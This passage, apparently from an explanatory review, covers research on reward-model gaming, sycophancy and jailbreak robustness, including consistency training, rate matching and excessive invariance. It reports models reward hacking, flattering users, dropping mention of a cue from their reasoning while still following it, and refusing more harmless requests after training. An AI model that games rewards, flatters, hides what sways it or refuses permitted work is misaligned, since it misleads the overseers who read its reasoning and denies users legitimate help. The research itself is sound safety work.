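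Crome seems mainly to improve overall judgment, and stability only slightly. Its accuracy fell by 19.8% between RewardBench and reWordBench, compared with 21.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. Some of the benefit may also come from knowledge passed on from Gemini. When the weaker Gemma 3 27B wrote the examples, the gain on RewardBench was 4.5 points instead of 6.6.

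When each reward model chose the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 45% of the time and the ordinary reward model's choice 22% of the time. The rest were ties.

### Correcting the score during training

Developers who can't retrain a judge can still adjust its scores. When their detector, which includes EST, found gaming during training, Akter and colleagues cut the scores of flagged answers by 20%, switched between judges at random, and filtered the training data.

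In one of their examples, the judge gave a heavily formatted answer 8.2 out of 10 and a clear, concise one 8.1, while people gave them 5.1 and 7.9. A 20% score cut would lower the formatted answer to about 6.6, so training would favour the concise one.

With these interventions, the trained models' win rate in human comparisons rose from 52.1% to 60.4%. The correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings was 0.82 with the interventions and 0.61 without them. Human comparisons are more direct evidence of better answers than an AI judge's preferences. But the gain doesn't show how much the rewrites contributed, because the detector also tracks human ratings. Akter and colleagues credit the gain mainly to the score cut and to switching judges, and developers can switch judges without a rewriting test. The result also needs to be repeated independently, given the inconsistencies elsewhere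 in the paper.

### Training the model to ignore a cue

The most direct approach is to train the model itself. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind researchers tested two ways of making a model answer as if a cue were absent. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, has three steps:

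1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its response.
2. Add a cue to the question, such as the user saying that they prefer a particular wrong option.
3. Train the model to give its original response to the altered question.

The DeepMind researchers' own method, activation consistency training (ACT), trains the model to match its internal activity across the two prompts instead of its response. It penalises the squared difference in activity at the end of the prompts, where their text is identical. Neither method needs an answer key, because the targets come from the model itself.

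The table shows how often models avoided the wrong option the user suggested and how accurately they answered ordinary MMLU questions. Each cell gives the results before training, after BCT and after ACT.

| Model | Avoided the suggested wrong option | Accuracy without a suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9%, 61.7%, 64.0% | 61.0%, 61.6%, 58.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8%, 79.5%, 80.1% | 81.4%, 82.3%, 83.3% |
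| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0%, 89.2%, 86.7% | 90.3%, 89.1%, 87.8% |

Both methods clearly helped the Gemma models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested with its reasoning turned off, had less room to improve, and ACT made almost no difference to its flattery. All three are much weaker than the best models of December 2026.

Consistency training uses the model's own response as the target, so it can also reinforce a fault the model already has. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning open models to misbehave in specific ways and then applying consistency training. Each row of the table covers 20 runs.

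| Behaviour and method | Runs in which it became rarer | Average change in its rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, ACT | 100% | −55.2 points |
| Reward hacking, BCT | 95% | −48.5 points |
| Flattery, ACT | 10% | +18.8 points |
| Flattery, BCT | 35% | +10.0 points |

The increase in flattery under BCT could be due to chance, but the other three results are very unlikely to be. These results are compatible with DeepMind's because the starting models differed. DeepMind started with ordinary models, which usually don't flatter when the user gives no opinion, so their original responses were mostly good targets. Africa and Mani started with models that often flattered even in the responses used as targets.

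Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking fell because it was brittle, with the models trying many different tricks, whereas flattery followed one steady pattern of praise and agreement. If so, consistency training tends to remove unstable gaming and keep stable exploits. Alternatively, any further training on a model's own answers might weaken a recently learned habit. They checked this by fine-tuning models on their own answers without any consistency step. This lowered reward hacking by 7.1 points, far too little to explain the effects of ACT and BCT.

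### When a model stops mentioning the cue

BCT trains the model on the whole target response, including any written reasoning. The target response never mentions the cue, such as the user's opinion, because the cue wasn't in the original question. The model can therefore learn to stop mentioning the cue while still following it.

In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B mentioned the cue much less often after BCT. They looked only at questions where adding the cue had switched the model's answer to the option the cue favoured. Anyone reading the models' reasoning for signs of flattery would have found fewer, even though the cue had changed the answers.

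Their alternative, rate matching, rewards only the choice of option. The model answers each question 128 times with the cue and 128 times without it. If p is the share of answers with the cue that choose the suggested option, and q is the share without it, each answer given with the cue earns

reward = −(p − q)(T − p),

where T is 1 if the answer chooses the suggested option and 0 if it doesn't. If the model chooses that option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it, choosing it earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and choosing another option earns −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. As p approaches q, both rewards shrink to zero. The model can still write whatever it likes about the cue.

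Rate matching mostly preserved mentions of the cue, although GPT-OSS 20B mentioned the cue used in training less often. Rate matching needed only 64 questions, compared with at least 2,000 for BCT, but generating 256 answers to each question takes much more computation.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) trains models to keep their attention stable under rewrites. Attention is how strongly a model draws on each earlier part of the text. Averaged over five models, this training reduced flattery on held-out tests far more than BCT did, though ACT did best on another flattery test. No method was best for every problem. When users repeatedly rejected a model's answers, BCT nearly eliminated its distressed replies, while all three methods that keep internal activity stable made such replies more common.

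### Ignoring differences that matter

Training for stability can also make a model or evaluator ignore differences that should change its answer. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) call this problem excessive invariance.

Enough faulty rewrites in the training data would teach a reward model to treat a dangerous instruction and a safe one as equally good. If an equivalence check passes a reversed instruction, like the study-drug order in Frias's audit, and the pair is used in training, the paraphrase penalty lowers the reward model's score for rating the two versions differently. An invariance test built with the same equivalence check would count the resulting change as an improvement.

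A model can also overgeneralize from correct examples. The answer to a multiple-choice question shouldn't depend on which option the user prefers, but medical advice should change if the user mentions a penicillin allergy. Irpan and colleagues warn that their models might learn to ignore too much, and their jailbreak experiments show a related problem. A jailbreak surrounds a harmful request with text, such as a role-play scenario, that gets the model to comply. BCT trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to refuse these requests as it would without the extra text.

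| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Before BCT | After BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that succeeded (ClearHarm) | 67.8% | 2.9% |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 89.5% | 77.9% |
| Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) | 98.1% | 73.1% |

These tests use harmless requests written to look harmful, so the model would refuse far fewer ordinary requests. Irpan and colleagues also expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would fix much of the problem. Crome applies the same remedy to reward models by training them on differences that matter as well as ones that don't.

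### Holding back some rewrites

Once developers train on a rewriting test, its score becomes a proxy that the model can game. A model might learn to ignore the phrase "I like answer A" without becoming less inclined to agree with users. Developers therefore need to reserve some rewrites for evaluation only.

The held-back rewrites should be of a different kind from those used in training, since new examples of the same kind may contain the same cue. Imran and colleagues trained on one cue, an argument for a wrong option, and tested on five others. BCT reduced flattery in both models on the training cue. On the other cues, it still helped Llama 3.1 8B, but GPT-OSS 20B showed no clear improvement on average, mainly because it became more easily swayed by a cue that spanned several turns of conversation. Rate matching reduced flattery less on the training cue, but it helped both models on the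 held-back ones. A test that used only the training cue would have wrongly ranked BCT above rate matching for GPT-OSS 20B.

Results on held-back rewrites can also be reassuring, as when the paraphrase penalty made a reward model more stable under typos and added text. But the model has to be tested on those rewrites after training. Akter and colleagues tried three new kinds of rewrite to test whether their detector still worked, so their results don't show whether a model trained with EST would learn to evade the detector.

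Developers who use the renamed check as a reward likewise need to hold back a different kind of test, such as new trains.

Held-back tests also lose their value if developers use them to choose between models, since selection can inflate scores too. Irpan and colleagues avoided this in their jailbreak experiments by choosing training settings on two datasets and reporting results on four others.
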